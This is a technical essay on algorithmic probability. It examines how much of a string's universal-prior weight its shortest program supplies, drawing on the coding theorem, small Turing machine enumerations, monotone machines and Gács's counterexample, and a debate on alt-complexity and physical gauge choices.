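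The limit of 2^(j+c) applies to each length separately. If we divide the combined weight of x by the weight of its shortest program, we get a condition on all lengths together:

1 / share = N_0 + N_1/2 + N_2/4 + N_3/8 + ...

For the string y in the toy machine, N_0 is 3 and all the other terms are zero, so the share is 1/3. On Miller's machine every N_j is 1, and the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. The rest of the weight can therefore come from other programs of the same minimal length or be spread over longer ones.

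The sum cannot exceed 2^c, so the terms N_j/2^j must approach zero as j grows. The number of programs for x may keep growing almost as fast as 2^j, but the combined weight of the programs at each length still becomes negligible.

### What unused code adds

One easy way to get many longer programs is to add code that never runs, often called dead code. Suppose a universal machine has a ten-bit instruction meaning "read a number n, skip n bits, and run the rest". The number must be written so that the machine can tell where it ends, and the method from Gács's notes does this with twice as many bits as n has in binary. The skipped bits can have any values, so each choice of n turns a program p into 2^n longer programs with the same output.

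| Skipped bits (n) | New programs | Added length of each, in bits | Combined weight relative to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13 | 2^(-12) |
| 10 | 2^10 | 28 | 2^(-18) |
| 1,000 | 2^1000 | 1,030 | 2^(-30) |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 1,000,050 | 2^(-50) |

The third row has about 10^301 new programs, but together they weigh only about a billionth as much as p. The 1,000 freely chosen bits multiply the number of programs by 2^1000, but they also make each program 1,000 bits longer, which divides its weight by the same factor. The total is smaller than p's weight because the ten-bit instruction and the twenty bits that encode the number divide it by a further 2^30.

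The total effect for all n can be found by grouping the numbers by their length in binary. There are 2^(t-1) numbers with t bits, and each contributes 2^(-10-2t) relative to p, so the group contributes 2^(-11-t). The sum over all t ≥ 1 is 2^(-11). Programs that begin with the skipping instruction and a valid number therefore supply 1/2,048 of every string x's weight.

The machine could read a program for n instead of n's digits. A number such as 2^1000, which takes 2,002 bits in the simple code, has a much shorter program, so programs with 2^1000 skipped bits would carry much more weight than before, even though each is more than 2^1000 bits long. But the weights of all programs for all numbers still add up to at most 1, so the programs with skipped bits together still supply at most 2^(-10) of x's weight.

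Unused code can also go in the middle of a program, and a real language has many ways to write it. The coding theorem limits their total effect, because m(x) already includes every such program. Unused code reduces the share severely only if skipping it takes almost no extra bits. On U_k, every program must contain k unused bits and needs no instruction to skip them, so the shares fall by the full factor of 2^k.

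### Does the prior count simplicity twice?

In *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, Lucius Bushnaq raises a puzzle about unused code. Suppose a 1,000-bit program outputs one prediction and a 2,000-bit program outputs another. Adding unused code to the shorter program can produce nearly 2^1000 different 2,000-bit programs that all give the first prediction. The simpler prediction already has far more programs, so a prior that also gives shorter programs more weight seems to reward simplicity twice.

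The answer is that the two advantages do not multiply. Let G be the number of bits that mark off the unused code. The first prediction gets 2^(-1000) from its original program. The 2,000-bit versions number about 2^(1000-G) and weigh 2^(-2000) each, so they add 2^(-1000-G). As one reply to Bushnaq calculates, the total is

2^(-1000) × (1 + 2^(-G))

which is hardly more than the original program supplies by itself. Another reply points out that one can add unused code to the 2,000-bit program just as well, which multiplies the second prediction's weight by a similar factor. With the skipping instruction above, the factor is exactly the same for both. The first prediction remains ahead by about 2^1000, not 2^2000.

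A prior that really counted simplicity twice would give each program a weight of 4^(-length). The original programs would then favour the first prediction by a factor of 4^1000 = 2^2000. Unused code would add even less than it does now, because each skipped bit would double the number of programs but divide the weight of each by four.

Bushnaq's example also suggests a different prior, which gives equal probability to all programs below some enormous length, such as 10^90 bytes, with the probability falling exponentially only beyond that limit. Bushnaq expected this prior to behave almost exactly like the universal prior. He was drawing a comparison with singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of neural networks, where the prior over a network's weights is usually uniform and simple functions have an advantage because more weight settings produce them.

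The basic comparison supports Bushnaq. If the limit is L bits, there are about 2^(L-1000) ways to extend the 1,000-bit program to the limit and about 2^(L-2000) ways to extend the 2,000-bit one. Marking the unused code reduces both counts by nearly the same factor, so the ratio is again about 2^1000, even though the prior has no explicit penalty for length below the limit. The universal prior's weighting arises in the same way, since 2^(-length) is the fraction of all long bit strings that begin with a given program.

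The uniform prior differs slightly in that it weights strings by 2^(-K(x,L)) instead of 2^(-K(x)), where L is the limit on program length and K(x,L) is the length of the shortest program for the pair x and L. An L-bit program for x describes both x and L, since its bits can be counted. By the coding theorem, there are therefore at most 2^(L - K(x,L)) such programs, up to a constant factor. Taking the shortest program for the pair and filling the remaining space with unused bits gives about the same number. Nearly all programs below the limit have lengths close to L, so this count determines the weight of x.

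The difference between K(x,L) and K(x) is at most about K(L), the length of the shortest program for the limit. For a round number such as 10^90, K(L) is small, and the two priors agree up to a modest factor and the usual constants. If L is an arbitrary number of similar size, K(L) is at least about 300 bits. A string that spells out L then gets roughly 2^300 times more weight, relative to other strings, than the universal prior would give it. Bushnaq's claim therefore holds best when the limit is easy to describe.

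Another reply in the discussion argues that a program's probability must fall at least exponentially with its length, because the number of programs with at most n bits grows exponentially with n and probabilities can't add up to more than 1. This is true of the average program of each length. A prior could still give a high probability to one particular long program, so applying the argument to individual programs requires assuming that programs of equal length get equal probability. The argument also sets only a minimum rate. The weight 4^(-length) falls faster than necessary, while 2^(-length) is close to the slowest fall possible.

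The exponential fall remains even if we count only shortest programs. Every string has a shortest program, and different strings have different ones. None is much longer than the string it outputs, because a program can always contain a copy of its output. The number of shortest programs with at most n bits therefore also grows exponentially. Bushnaq thought this relevant to the long philosophical argument about whether the penalty for length is justified. This result makes the penalty less arbitrary, but it still depends on the choice of machine, which determines which programs are short.

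## What do counts over small machines show?

No method computes m(x) or K(x) for a universal machine, but researchers can run every machine below a certain size. Hector Zenil, Fernando Soler-Toscano, Jean-Paul Delahaye and Nicolas Gauvrit based the Coding Theorem Method on this idea. They count how often each string appears among the outputs, then use its frequency to estimate m(x) and -log2 of that frequency to estimate K(x). The second estimate relies on the coding theorem and leaves out the machine-dependent constant.

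### Running every five-state machine

The method uses Turing machines, simple theoretical computers with a head that moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. A machine with n states has a table with 2n entries, one for each combination of a state and a symbol under the head. Each entry is an instruction to write a symbol and then either halt or move the head left or right and switch to one of the n states. There are two possible instructions that halt and 4n that don't, so there are (4n+2)^(2n) machines, about 11 billion with four states and 26.6 trillion with five.

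Every machine starts on a blank tape, once with 0 as the blank symbol and once with 1. If the machine halts, its output is the string in the cells its head visited. A string's frequency is the fraction of all halting runs that output it.

Every four-state machine that halts does so within 107 steps, so one still running after that will never halt. The limit for five states was still unknown when Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, ran the five-state machines for up to 500 steps each. Because of symmetries, they had to run only 4/11 of the machines, which took 18 days on 25 processors. The five-state machines produced 99,608 different strings, compared with 1,832 for four-state machines. The 99,608 include every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 12-bit strings.

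To check the cut-off, the team ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps, and 50 of them halted after step 500. The team had used a fitted curve to estimate the chance that a halting machine needs more than 500 steps at about 6 × 10^(-173), which cannot be right given those 50 machines. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since proved that the longest halting run takes 47,176,870 steps.

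The late machines in the sample were still fewer than two in a hundred million of those that halted, too few to matter for common strings. But the rarest strings have frequencies of about two in a trillion, so late machines could change their values considerably. Moving to six states would multiply the number of machines by about 3,600, and according to *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026), researchers can cover them only by sampling or partial enumeration.

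### Frequency and the smallest machine

A five-state machine has ten instructions, but many halt after using only a few. In *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues sampled 2.8 trillion machines and recorded the fewest instructions that any of them used to produce each string.

| Instructions used by the smallest machine | Mean length of the strings | Mean of -log2(frequency) |
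|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 7 | 7.8 | 20.1 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| 9 | 12.6 | 31.4 |
| 10 | 17.3 | 37.6 |

Strings with small machines are much more frequent. The correlation between the number of instructions and -log2 of the frequency is 0.83, and it is still 0.81 when string length is held constant.

Part of this agreement comes from the method itself. All tables count equally, but small machines get more weight for the same reason that short programs do under Bushnaq's uniform prior. An entry that a machine never uses can have any of 22 values, so a set of N instructions that is enough to produce a string appears in 22^(10-N) tables. Each additional instruction divides this number by 22, a reduction of log2(22), or about 4.5 bits.

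For the shortest strings, the published frequencies let us calculate how much the smallest machines contribute. A machine outputs 1 only if its first instruction writes 1 and halts, which is true of one machine in 22. These machines account for 17.5% of the halting runs, so about 26% of all runs halt.

The smallest machines for 11 use two instructions. The first writes 1, moves left or right, and switches to one of the four other states, and the second writes 1 and halts. There are eight such pairs, and each appears in one of every 22^2 = 484 machines. Together they account for 8/484 of all runs, or 6.4% of the halting ones. 11 has a total frequency of 9.96%, so the smallest machines supply 64% of it and machines that use more instructions supply the rest. The table gives the same calculation for three strings.

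| Output | Instructions needed | Instruction sets of that size | Their combined share | Share of one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 2 | 8 | 64% | 8% |
| 111 | 3 | 24 | 37% | 1.5% |

Many of these sets differ only in the names of the states. If renamed copies count as a single machine, one smallest machine accounts for 32% of the frequency of 11 and 18% of the frequency of 111.

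The share falls quickly over these three strings, but the enumeration can't show whether it would keep falling. Strings that need all ten instructions get no contribution from larger machines, because the enumeration contains none. The rarest strings' value of 39.06 bits corresponds to exactly 24 halting runs. The four states other than the starting state can be renamed in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, so each of these strings comes from essentially one machine. The mean value for the ten-instruction strings, 37.6 bits, corresponds to about 67 runs, or roughly three different machines. Machines with six or more states would add to the weight of all these strings.

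In *An Additively Optimal Interpreter for Approximating Kolmogorov Prefix Complexity*, Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024) made a similar comparison on a universal prefix machine, to which the coding theorem applies directly. They ran all 2.2 trillion programs of at most 40 bits in IMP2, a small programming language they had designed. About 3.8 million halted properly and produced 145 different strings, including all those of up to six bits. The rank correlation between a string's frequency and the length of the shortest program found for it was 0.986, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the strings in the same order. Among strings of equal length, the correlation was still about 0.92.

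These numbers don't give the shortest program's share of m(x) either, because Leyva-Acosta and colleagues counted every halting program equally, whatever its length. In m(x), a 40-bit program has only about a millionth of the weight of a 20-bit one. Weighting the same programs by 2^(-length) would give a lower estimate of m(x). The team suggests that further work with both measures could lead to a lower bound on the constant in the coding theorem.

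### Do different methods agree?

The four-state and five-state counts rank the 1,832 strings they share similarly (rank correlation 0.93), and their values differ by at most about 5 bits. Much of this agreement comes from string length. The 126 most frequent outputs of the five-state machines are exactly the strings of one to six bits, shortest first. Regularity matters mainly among strings of the same length. Of the seven-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 are the most frequent, 0101010 is close behind, and irregular strings such as 0001011 come last.

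Zenil, Soler-Toscano and colleagues (2012), in *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and an Empirical Validation of the Coding Theorem Method*, ran all 1.8 trillion four-state machines whose heads move in four directions on a grid. For strings that ordinary four-state machines also produce, the complexity values from the two types of machine had a correlation of 0.998.

The two counts aren't independent, so they aren't strong evidence that the choice of machine hardly matters. A grid machine outputs a single row only if its head never moves up or down, so the same sets of instructions produce the row in both counts. The counts differ only in the length of an instruction, which is log2(34), or 5.1 bits, on the grid and log2(18), or 4.2 bits, on the tape.

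Soler-Toscano and colleagues quote Chaitin, who concluded in a report on Zenil's doctoral thesis that most reasonable ways of describing short strings give consistent measures of complexity. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) supports this with a different family of small programs, which it ranks by length instead of frequency. The resulting order of short strings is similar to the Coding Theorem Method's.

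IMP2 is a counterexample. It is a reasonable universal machine, but its frequencies match those of the Turing machines only in that longer strings are rarer. The rank correlation between the two sets of frequencies is 0.85 over all strings, but zero among strings of any one length. Within each length, IMP2 produces numerically smaller strings more often, probably because it stores its output as numbers and small numbers need shorter programs. The Turing machines produce a string and its complement, with 0s and 1s swapped, equally often. Taking complements reverses the numerical order, so the correlations in the two halves of the list cancel.

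Ordinary compression programs offer another check, but they can't compress a string of a dozen bits, so Zenil and colleagues combined strings into files of 100. They sorted the strings of each length from 10 to 15 bits into ten groups by estimated complexity and made 100 files from each group, 6,000 in all. They wrote the 0s and 1s of each string in a file with a different pair of symbols, so that the compressor would find few patterns running across strings. Files of strings estimated to be more complex compressed less well at every length except 15 bits, where the machines had produced fewer than half of the possible strings. The test supports the order of the estimates, but it doesn't measure how a string's weight divides among its programs.

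In *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017) tested whether weaker machines also favour simple strings. The weakest were finite-state transducers, which turn an input into an output with no memory beyond a fixed number of states. The others were 40,000 context-free grammars, which build strings by replacing one symbol at a time, and four-state Turing machines with cut-offs below 107 steps. The more powerful the model, the closer its ranking came to that of the five-state machines. The weaker models missed the most complex strings.

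The team concludes that algorithmic probability accounts for up to 60% of the bias towards simplicity even in the weakest model. But it measured this against the five-state count, which is only a rough substitute for m(x). The transducers also provided little output to compare, since around 80% of their outputs in the larger runs were the empty string.

### Why the frequencies are not the universal prior

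The invariance theorem and the coding theorem do not guarantee that the frequencies converge to m(x) as the number of states grows. Soler-Toscano and colleagues write that they do, but both theorems allow a constant error for every string. For example, m(1) is a fixed positive number on a universal machine, but only one table in 4n+2 outputs the string 1. Its frequency among halting machines therefore tends to zero unless the fraction of machines that halt shrinks just as fast. Between four and five states, that fraction fell only from about 27% to 26%, while the frequency of 1 fell from 20.5% to 17.5%.

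The constant in the coding theorem is a greater problem. All the estimates for five-state machines lie between 2.5 and 39.1 bits, while the indexing program in its proof probably needs several hundred bits on a simple universal machine. A five-state table holds only about 45 bits, so no machine in the enumeration could contain an indexing program. The simple strings are frequent because small sets of instructions produce them directly and leave the rest of the table free to vary. The counts are therefore not a test of the theorem, which concerns strings whose many long programs have nothing in common.

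### Maps from inputs to outputs

Many systems in science turn a large set of inputs into a smaller set of outputs without being universal computers. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, studied the probability P(x) that a random input gives the output x. If the map is computable, so is P(x), and the simple coding argument that fails for m(x) gives

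P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x) + constant)

where the constant covers a description of the map and the number of inputs. Complex outputs must therefore be rare if the map is simple.

However, a simple output x can be rare, because the inputs of an ordinary map need not include any short program for x. A map that copies its million-bit input outputs a million 0s with probability 2^(-1,000,000), although that string has a very short program. The ratio 2^(-K(x))/P(x) is then enormous, so it can't be a share between 0 and 1.

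Dingle and colleagues tested the upper bound using a compression measure in place of K(x) and two constants for each map. One map takes an RNA sequence of 55 bases to the shape it folds into. There are about 10^33 sequences and 10^13 shapes, and fewer than 0.1% of the shapes account for half of the sequences. Another map is a model of the daily rhythm in cells. It has 15 adjustable parameters, and its output records when a concentration rises and falls. Here 2% of the outputs account for half of the inputs. In both cases the frequent outputs were simple, and the probabilities stayed roughly below the bound.

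A third map multiplies a string of 32 bits by a table of 1,024 random entries, each 1 or -1, and records whether each result is negative. It also strongly favours a few outputs, but those outputs are no simpler than the others. Describing the table takes 1,024 bits, far more than it takes to describe any 32-bit output, so the constant makes the bound useless. When Dingle and colleagues instead built the table by repeatedly shifting a single row, the preference for simple outputs appeared only if that row was simple.

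Simple but rare outputs appear so regularly that *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats their abundance as a characteristic feature of such maps. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs can't have much total probability. A random input therefore usually leads to an output near the bound, even if most possible outputs lie far below it.

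*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applies the argument to neural networks. The input is a random setting of the network's parameters, and the output is the function the network computes. A function of seven yes-or-no variables, for example, can be written as a string of 2^7 = 128 answers, one for each combination of values. The map is simple, since one short program can evaluate a network of any size from its list of parameters, and there are far more parameter settings than functions. In October 2025, *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* still listed deep neural networks among the systems known to favour simple outputs. But the argument again gives only an upper bound on a function's probability, so some functions with short programs can be very rare. According to the 2018 paper, networks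 should fail to predict the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, which is a short program whose output looks random.

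## Does the result hold for sequences that keep growing?

The coding theorem is about programs that print a finite string and halt, but Solomonoff wanted to predict data that keep arriving. A program that prints exactly a thousand days of weather records and stops doesn't help predict the next day. Also, when x is a string of n zeros, K(x) is about K(n), so the weight m(x) depends on how briefly n can be described, which has no bearing on whether another zero will follow.

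For growing data, Solomonoff used the sequence prior M(x), which counts every program whose output begins with x. The coding theorem fails for this prior, so the shortest program's share of M(x) has no fixed minimum. However, the share falls extremely slowly as the strings get longer in the worst cases that mathematicians have constructed.

### Machines that cannot revise their output

A monotone machine reads its input and writes its output one bit at a time, and it may run forever. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes the output tape as one-way and write-only, so further input can extend the output but can't change the bits already written.

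M(x) is the probability that a universal monotone machine, fed with coin flips, produces an output that begins with x. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, writes it as the sum of 2^(-length) over all minimal programs for x. A program is minimal if its output begins with x and no shorter beginning of the program would have been enough. The monotone complexity Km(x) is the length of the shortest of these programs, so the share is now

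share = 2^(-Km(x)) / M(x)

A machine with three kinds of program shows how these numbers behave. It prints zeros forever after reading 0, prints 010101... forever after reading 11, and copies each further input bit to the output after reading 10.

| x | M(x) | Km(x) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8 | 1 | 4/7 |
| 00 | 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 | 1 | 8/9 |
| 000 | 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32 | 1 | 16/17 |
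| 01 | 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16 | 2 | 4/5 |
| 011 | 1/32 | 5 | 1 |

All three kinds of program can produce a first 0. A second 0 rules out 11, and each further 0 halves the copying program's contribution, so program 0's share of the weight rises towards 1. To estimate the probability that y follows x, Gács divides M(xy) by M(x). On this machine, the probability of a third 0 is 17/32 divided by 9/16, or 17/18.

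### The shortest program for noisy data

Suppose x records n flips of a fair coin, and a universal monotone machine has a 20-bit program that copies its remaining input. This program followed by x is n + 20 bits long. It doesn't have to encode the length of x, because it never has to stop.

For most records, no other program is much shorter. M(x) summed over all n-bit strings is at most 1, so at most one string in 1,024 has M(x) ≥ 2^(10-n). For all the others, the shortest program's share is at least 2^(-n-20) / 2^(10-n) = 2^(-30), or about a billionth. This lower bound is the same for a hundred flips as for a trillion.

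The shortest program for a thousand coin flips consists of about 20 bits of instructions and 1,000 bits that record the flips. It grows by about one bit with every flip, and it doesn't favour heads or tails for the next one. Gács gives an example in which every other digit of a sequence comes from π and the rest are random. A fixed piece of code can produce the digits of π, but each random digit adds log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the 500 random digits in the first thousand take about 1,660 bits.

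A biased coin takes fewer bits per flip, about 0.47 on average if heads has probability 0.9. We can assign "heads" the first nine tenths of the interval between 0 and 1 and "tails" the last tenth, then divide each part in the same proportions for the second flip, and so on. The part assigned to x has a length equal to the probability of x. It always contains an interval at least a quarter as long that corresponds to all inputs beginning with a particular string of bits. A decoder can read those bits and print each flip as soon as the bits read so far determine it.

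This method, called arithmetic coding, works for any computable probability measure μ, meaning any rule from which an algorithm can calculate the probability of each string. It gives

Km(x) ≤ -log2 μ(x) + K(μ) + constant

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the rule. Kolmogorov and his students used the same idea to estimate the complexity of Russian texts, as Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin (2017) recount in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*. A reader stated probabilities for the next letter, and the letter that actually came added -log2 of its stated probability to the total.

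### Why separate codewords no longer fit

Levin conjectured that Km(x) exceeds -log2 M(x) by at most a constant, just as K(x) exceeds -log2 m(x) by at most a constant. According to Hutter, Levin could prove this only up to a logarithmic term. Gács (1983) showed in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* that the conjecture is false.

Arithmetic coding doesn't work for M because the division of the space for x between x0 and x1 must be fixed from the start. An algorithm can only estimate M from below, so either part may still grow. The codeword procedure from the coding theorem allows weights to grow, but only if the weights of all strings add up to at most 1, and the values of M add up to infinity. Every string of zeros, whatever its length, has an M value at least as large as the weight of a program that prints zeros forever, so these strings alone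 make the sum infinite.

There isn't enough space to give every string its own codewords, so strings that extend one another have to share. A codeword for 0001 must also serve for 000, 00 and 0, so the space for 0001 lies inside the space for 000, which lies inside the space for 00. When a string needs more space than it has, it must move to a larger unbroken piece, which must also lie inside the space for each of its prefixes. Each move wastes some space, and the waste accumulates from one level of nesting to the next.

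Gács analyses the problem as a game about computer memory. One player, User, requests space for strings and may increase any request later, but the request for x must always be at least the sum of the requests for x0 and x1. The other player, Server, assigns space and can never take it back. Each string needs one unbroken stretch at least as large as its request, because only an unbroken stretch has a short address. User's requests may total at most 1/d of the memory. If Server could always satisfy them for some fixed d, Levin's conjecture would be true, with a constant of about log2 d.

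Shen and colleagues describe a strategy that can give User an initial advantage. It uses many pairs of strings, where the two strings in each pair share a beginning. User requests half a block of memory for one string in each pair. Server can either keep the other half free or give it to a different pair.

If Server keeps the other half of the block free, User requests nothing more for that group. User's later requests are for larger blocks, so the free half is useless, and Server has used a whole block for a request of half a block. If Server gives the other half away, User requests half a block for the group's second member. The group now needs one unbroken block, so Server has to find a new one and has used one and a half blocks for a request of one. In both cases Server uses at least 1.5 times the space that User requested.

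User can now apply this strategy recursively. Each group gets twelve members, and User replaces the simple request for each member with the whole strategy on a smaller scale, requesting at most an eighth of a block in total. User continues until Server has kept a block in reserve for every group. In the worst case for User, a group's earlier small requests add up to one block and use 1.5 blocks. The last request, for an eighth of a block, uses another whole block that was empty. Server has then used 2.5 blocks for requests totaling 1.125 blocks, a ratio of about 2.2. Further repetitions increase this ratio without limit, so User can win for every d.

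User's strategy is an algorithm, so it can play against the universal monotone machine itself. Each time a program prints a string, the program's stretch of inputs counts as space that Server has assigned to that string. User's final requests, multiplied by d, form a semimeasure that an algorithm can estimate from below. M(x) is at least a fraction of this semimeasure, and the fraction shrinks only in proportion to 1/(log2 d)^2 as d grows. Some string must have a request larger than any single program's stretch for it, so its M(x) exceeds the weight of its shortest program by a factor of about d/(log2 d)^2. This factor grows without limit as User chooses larger d, so the shortest program's share of M(x) has no positive lower bound.

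The coding theorem holds again for strings from a computable list in which none is the beginning of another, such as texts that all close with an end marker. For these strings, Km(x), K(x) and -log2 M(x) agree up to a constant that depends on the list (Shen et al.).

### How fast the gap can grow

Strings of the same length cannot extend one another. Hutter notes that, once the length n is given, an ordinary code can therefore describe x in about -log2 M(x) bits. A program can begin by computing n, which gives

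Km(x) ≤ -log2 M(x) + K(n) + constant

The gap between Km(x) and -log2 M(x) is therefore small for every string whose length has a short description, even if that length is 2^(2^1000).

Another bound doesn't depend on the length of x. If k is a whole number with M(x) > 2^(-k), then x belongs to the tree of all strings whose value of M exceeds 2^(-k). This tree has fewer than 2^k branches, because the ends of different branches don't extend one another, so their values of M add up to at most 1. An algorithm can discover the tree gradually as its estimates of M rise, and number the branches in order of appearance. A branch keeps its number when it gets longer, so a program that contains k and a k-bit branch number can print the whole branch, including x.

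The branch number takes about -log2 M(x) bits, and encoding k in self-delimiting form adds about 2 log2 k. If a 300-bit program prints the binary digits of π forever, k is never more than 301, so the gap is at most about 18 bits plus the constant, however many digits x contains. For an arbitrary string of n bits, k is at most about n, so the gap is at most about 2 log2 n. Schmidhuber proves a related result for machines that may revise their output as long as it never moves back in alphabetical order. On these machines, the probability of an output also matches the weight of its shortest description up to a small corrective factor.

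Gács showed that for infinitely many binary strings the gap exceeds a version of the inverse Ackermann function of their length. This function grows without limit, but it stays below 5 for any length anyone could write out in digits. *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (Day, 2009) raised the lower bound to the order of log2 log2 n. The improvement comes from changing User's strategy. If User deals with the groups one after another, the number of branches grows like a tower of powers, and the strings become extremely long. In Shen and colleagues' version of Day's proof, User deals with many groups at once, so much shorter strings are enough.

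The table compares the two bounds for binary strings, leaving out constants and smaller terms.

| Length in bits | Gap that some strings reach (Day) | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 bits | 20 bits |
| 10^6 | 4.3 bits | 40 bits |
| 10^12 | 5.3 bits | 80 bits |
| 10^100 | 8.4 bits | 664 bits |

Day's bound holds for infinitely many lengths, not for every length, so the middle column shows only how slowly it grows. Squaring the length adds one bit to the bound. The shortest program's worst-case share falls at least as fast as 1/log2 n along these lengths, but no faster than about 1/n^2. For strings of a million bits, these formulas give about a twentieth and about a trillionth, each multiplied by an unknown factor that depends on the machine. Shen and colleagues remarked in 2017 that the two bounds were still far apart.

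Hutter reports that the gap can grow logarithmically if each term of the sequence can be any natural number instead of a bit. Gács proved that the earlier upper bound is the best possible in this case.

The failure matters less than the machine constant for any sequence that one could store. Even for a sequence of 10^24 bits, the gap is at most about 160 bits plus a constant, while the coding theorem probably already allows a gap of several hundred bits in binary lambda calculus.

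### Sequences from a random source

User constructs the bad strings by reacting to everything a particular machine does. A random source with a computable measure μ is very unlikely to produce them. To see why, suppose that M(x) never exceeds 2^k × μ(x) along a sequence. By arithmetic coding, the shortest program for x has a weight of at least μ(x) × 2^(-K(μ)-b), where b is a constant of the machine. Dividing this by M(x) gives

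share ≥ 2^(-(K(μ) + b + k))

for every beginning x of the sequence, however long.

The probability that a sequence from the source μ has any beginning x with M(x) > 2^k × μ(x) is at most 2^(-k). Take the first such x in each sequence that has one. None of these strings extends another, so their values of M add up to at most 1. Each has a probability under μ of less than 2^(-k) × M(x), so their probabilities add up to at most 2^(-k). With k = 10, the share for the fair coin and its 20-bit copying program stays above 2^(-30) at every length at once with a probability of at least 1,023/1,024, whereas the earlier calculation covered only one length at a time.

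Whether some k works for a given sequence depends on whether the sequence is random for μ. Per Martin-Löf defined a sequence as random if it passes every statistical test of a certain kind. Each test is an algorithm that takes a level, such as one in a million, and lists beginnings whose total probability is below that level. A sequence fails the test if, at every level, the list contains one of its beginnings. By the Levin–Schnorr theorem, a sequence is random for μ exactly when -log2 μ(x) exceeds Km(x) by at most a constant for all its beginnings x. Hutter gives the corresponding condition for M, that M(x) is at most a constant times μ(x).

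The gap therefore stays bounded along every random sequence, and the share stays above some positive number. Hutter stresses that this number depends on the sequence. Every finite string, including those that User constructs, is the beginning of some random sequence under the fair-coin measure, so no single positive lower bound holds for all of them. The argument also assumes that the source has a computable measure, which Hutter doesn't consider restrictive in practice.

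## Does it hold for functions and laws of physics?

A sorting program computes a function, a rule that assigns an output to every input. Given any list of numbers, it returns the same numbers in ascending order. Many programs compute this function, because there are many sorting methods, such as bubblesort, quicksort and mergesort, and countless ways to write each one. By the coding theorem, a single program supplies at least a fixed share of any finite string's weight. Nate Soares's *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* (2022) started an online debate about whether the same is true of functions.

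Soares objected to measuring a function's simplicity by its shortest program alone. Let w(f) be the combined weight of a function f, the sum of 2^(-length) over all self-delimiting programs that compute f. His alternative, alt-complexity, is

alt-complexity of f = -log2 w(f)

If a function f has exactly two programs, each 17 bits long, their combined weight is 2 × 2^(-17) = 2^(-16). The alt-complexity of f is therefore 16 bits, even though its shortest program is 17 bits long. Alt-complexity is also the surprise, in bits, of someone who expects a program chosen by coin flips and learns that it computes f. Information theorists call this a cross-entropy.

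### Arbitrary choices in physics

A program that draws a room needs coordinates. The programmer can put the origin in the centre of the room or in a corner, and point the axes in various directions. Soares's intuition was that these choices make the program longer without making the picture more complicated, since any other choice would give a program of about the same length.

The laws of physics also leave many choices open. One can put the zero point anywhere, and relativity lets any steadily moving observer count as at rest. The choice of gauge is more abstract, and voltage is a familiar example. Only the difference in voltage between the two ends of a battery has any effect, so an engineer can label the ends of a 1.5-volt battery 0 and 1.5, or 100 and 101.5.

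Quantum mechanics describes a charged particle by a wave that has a size and a phase at each place. The phase is an angle, like the position of a clock hand. Adding the same angle to the phase everywhere has no observable effect. The added angle can even vary with place and time, provided that one also adjusts the electromagnetic potentials, from which physicists calculate electric and magnetic forces. The adjusted potentials give exactly the same forces. Choosing a gauge means choosing one of these equivalent descriptions.

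A program that simulates physics has to use some gauge, and each choice of gauge gives a different program with the same observable results. If each program spells out an arbitrary gauge, all of them are extremely long, but there are so many that their combined weight can be large. Physics would then look complicated by the length of any one of these programs but simple by alt-complexity. Soares took this as evidence for alt-complexity, since Occam's razor leads us to expect simple laws.

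### Running every gauge at once

Several readers replied that the negative logarithm of the combined weight was already a standard quantity, and that by the coding theorem it differs from the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Soares asked what the single short program guaranteed by the theorem would be for a universe with an enormous number of gauges.

The commenter interstice answered with a version of the indexing program that runs the simulation with every gauge and every initial state, groups the runs by what an observer would record, and uses a codeword to pick out one group. Runs that differ only in gauge produce the same record by definition, so they add weight to the same group.

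Soares asked how the program would match gauges to quantum states, since changing the gauge requires changing the state. According to interstice, the program doesn't need that information, because it can run all the pairs and sort them by their results. It might then contain the instruction to follow group 657, whereas each program in the cluster would contain a gauge number with an enormous number of digits.

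For gauges, there is also a more direct way to get a short program. Take ten dials with 256 positions each, and suppose that an observer can see only the angles between them. She can't tell if someone turns all ten by the same amount. A program with b bits of instructions and eight bits for each dial has b + 80 bits, and 256 such programs give the same observations. Together they weigh

2^8 × 2^(-(b + 80)) = 2^(-(b + 72))

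Another program sets the first dial to zero and lists only the other nine. It has b + 72 bits, plus r bits for the instruction about the first dial, so the 256 programs together have 2^r times its weight.

This factor depends only on the length of the instruction, not on the number of equivalent programs. If each of a million grid points had its own free dial, there would be 2^8,000,000 equivalent programs. Together they would still outweigh a program that used a rule to set every dial to zero by a factor of only 2^r, where r is now the length of that rule. Physicists routinely fix a gauge with a short rule, so even if a program has to use some gauge, it doesn't have to list an arbitrary one.

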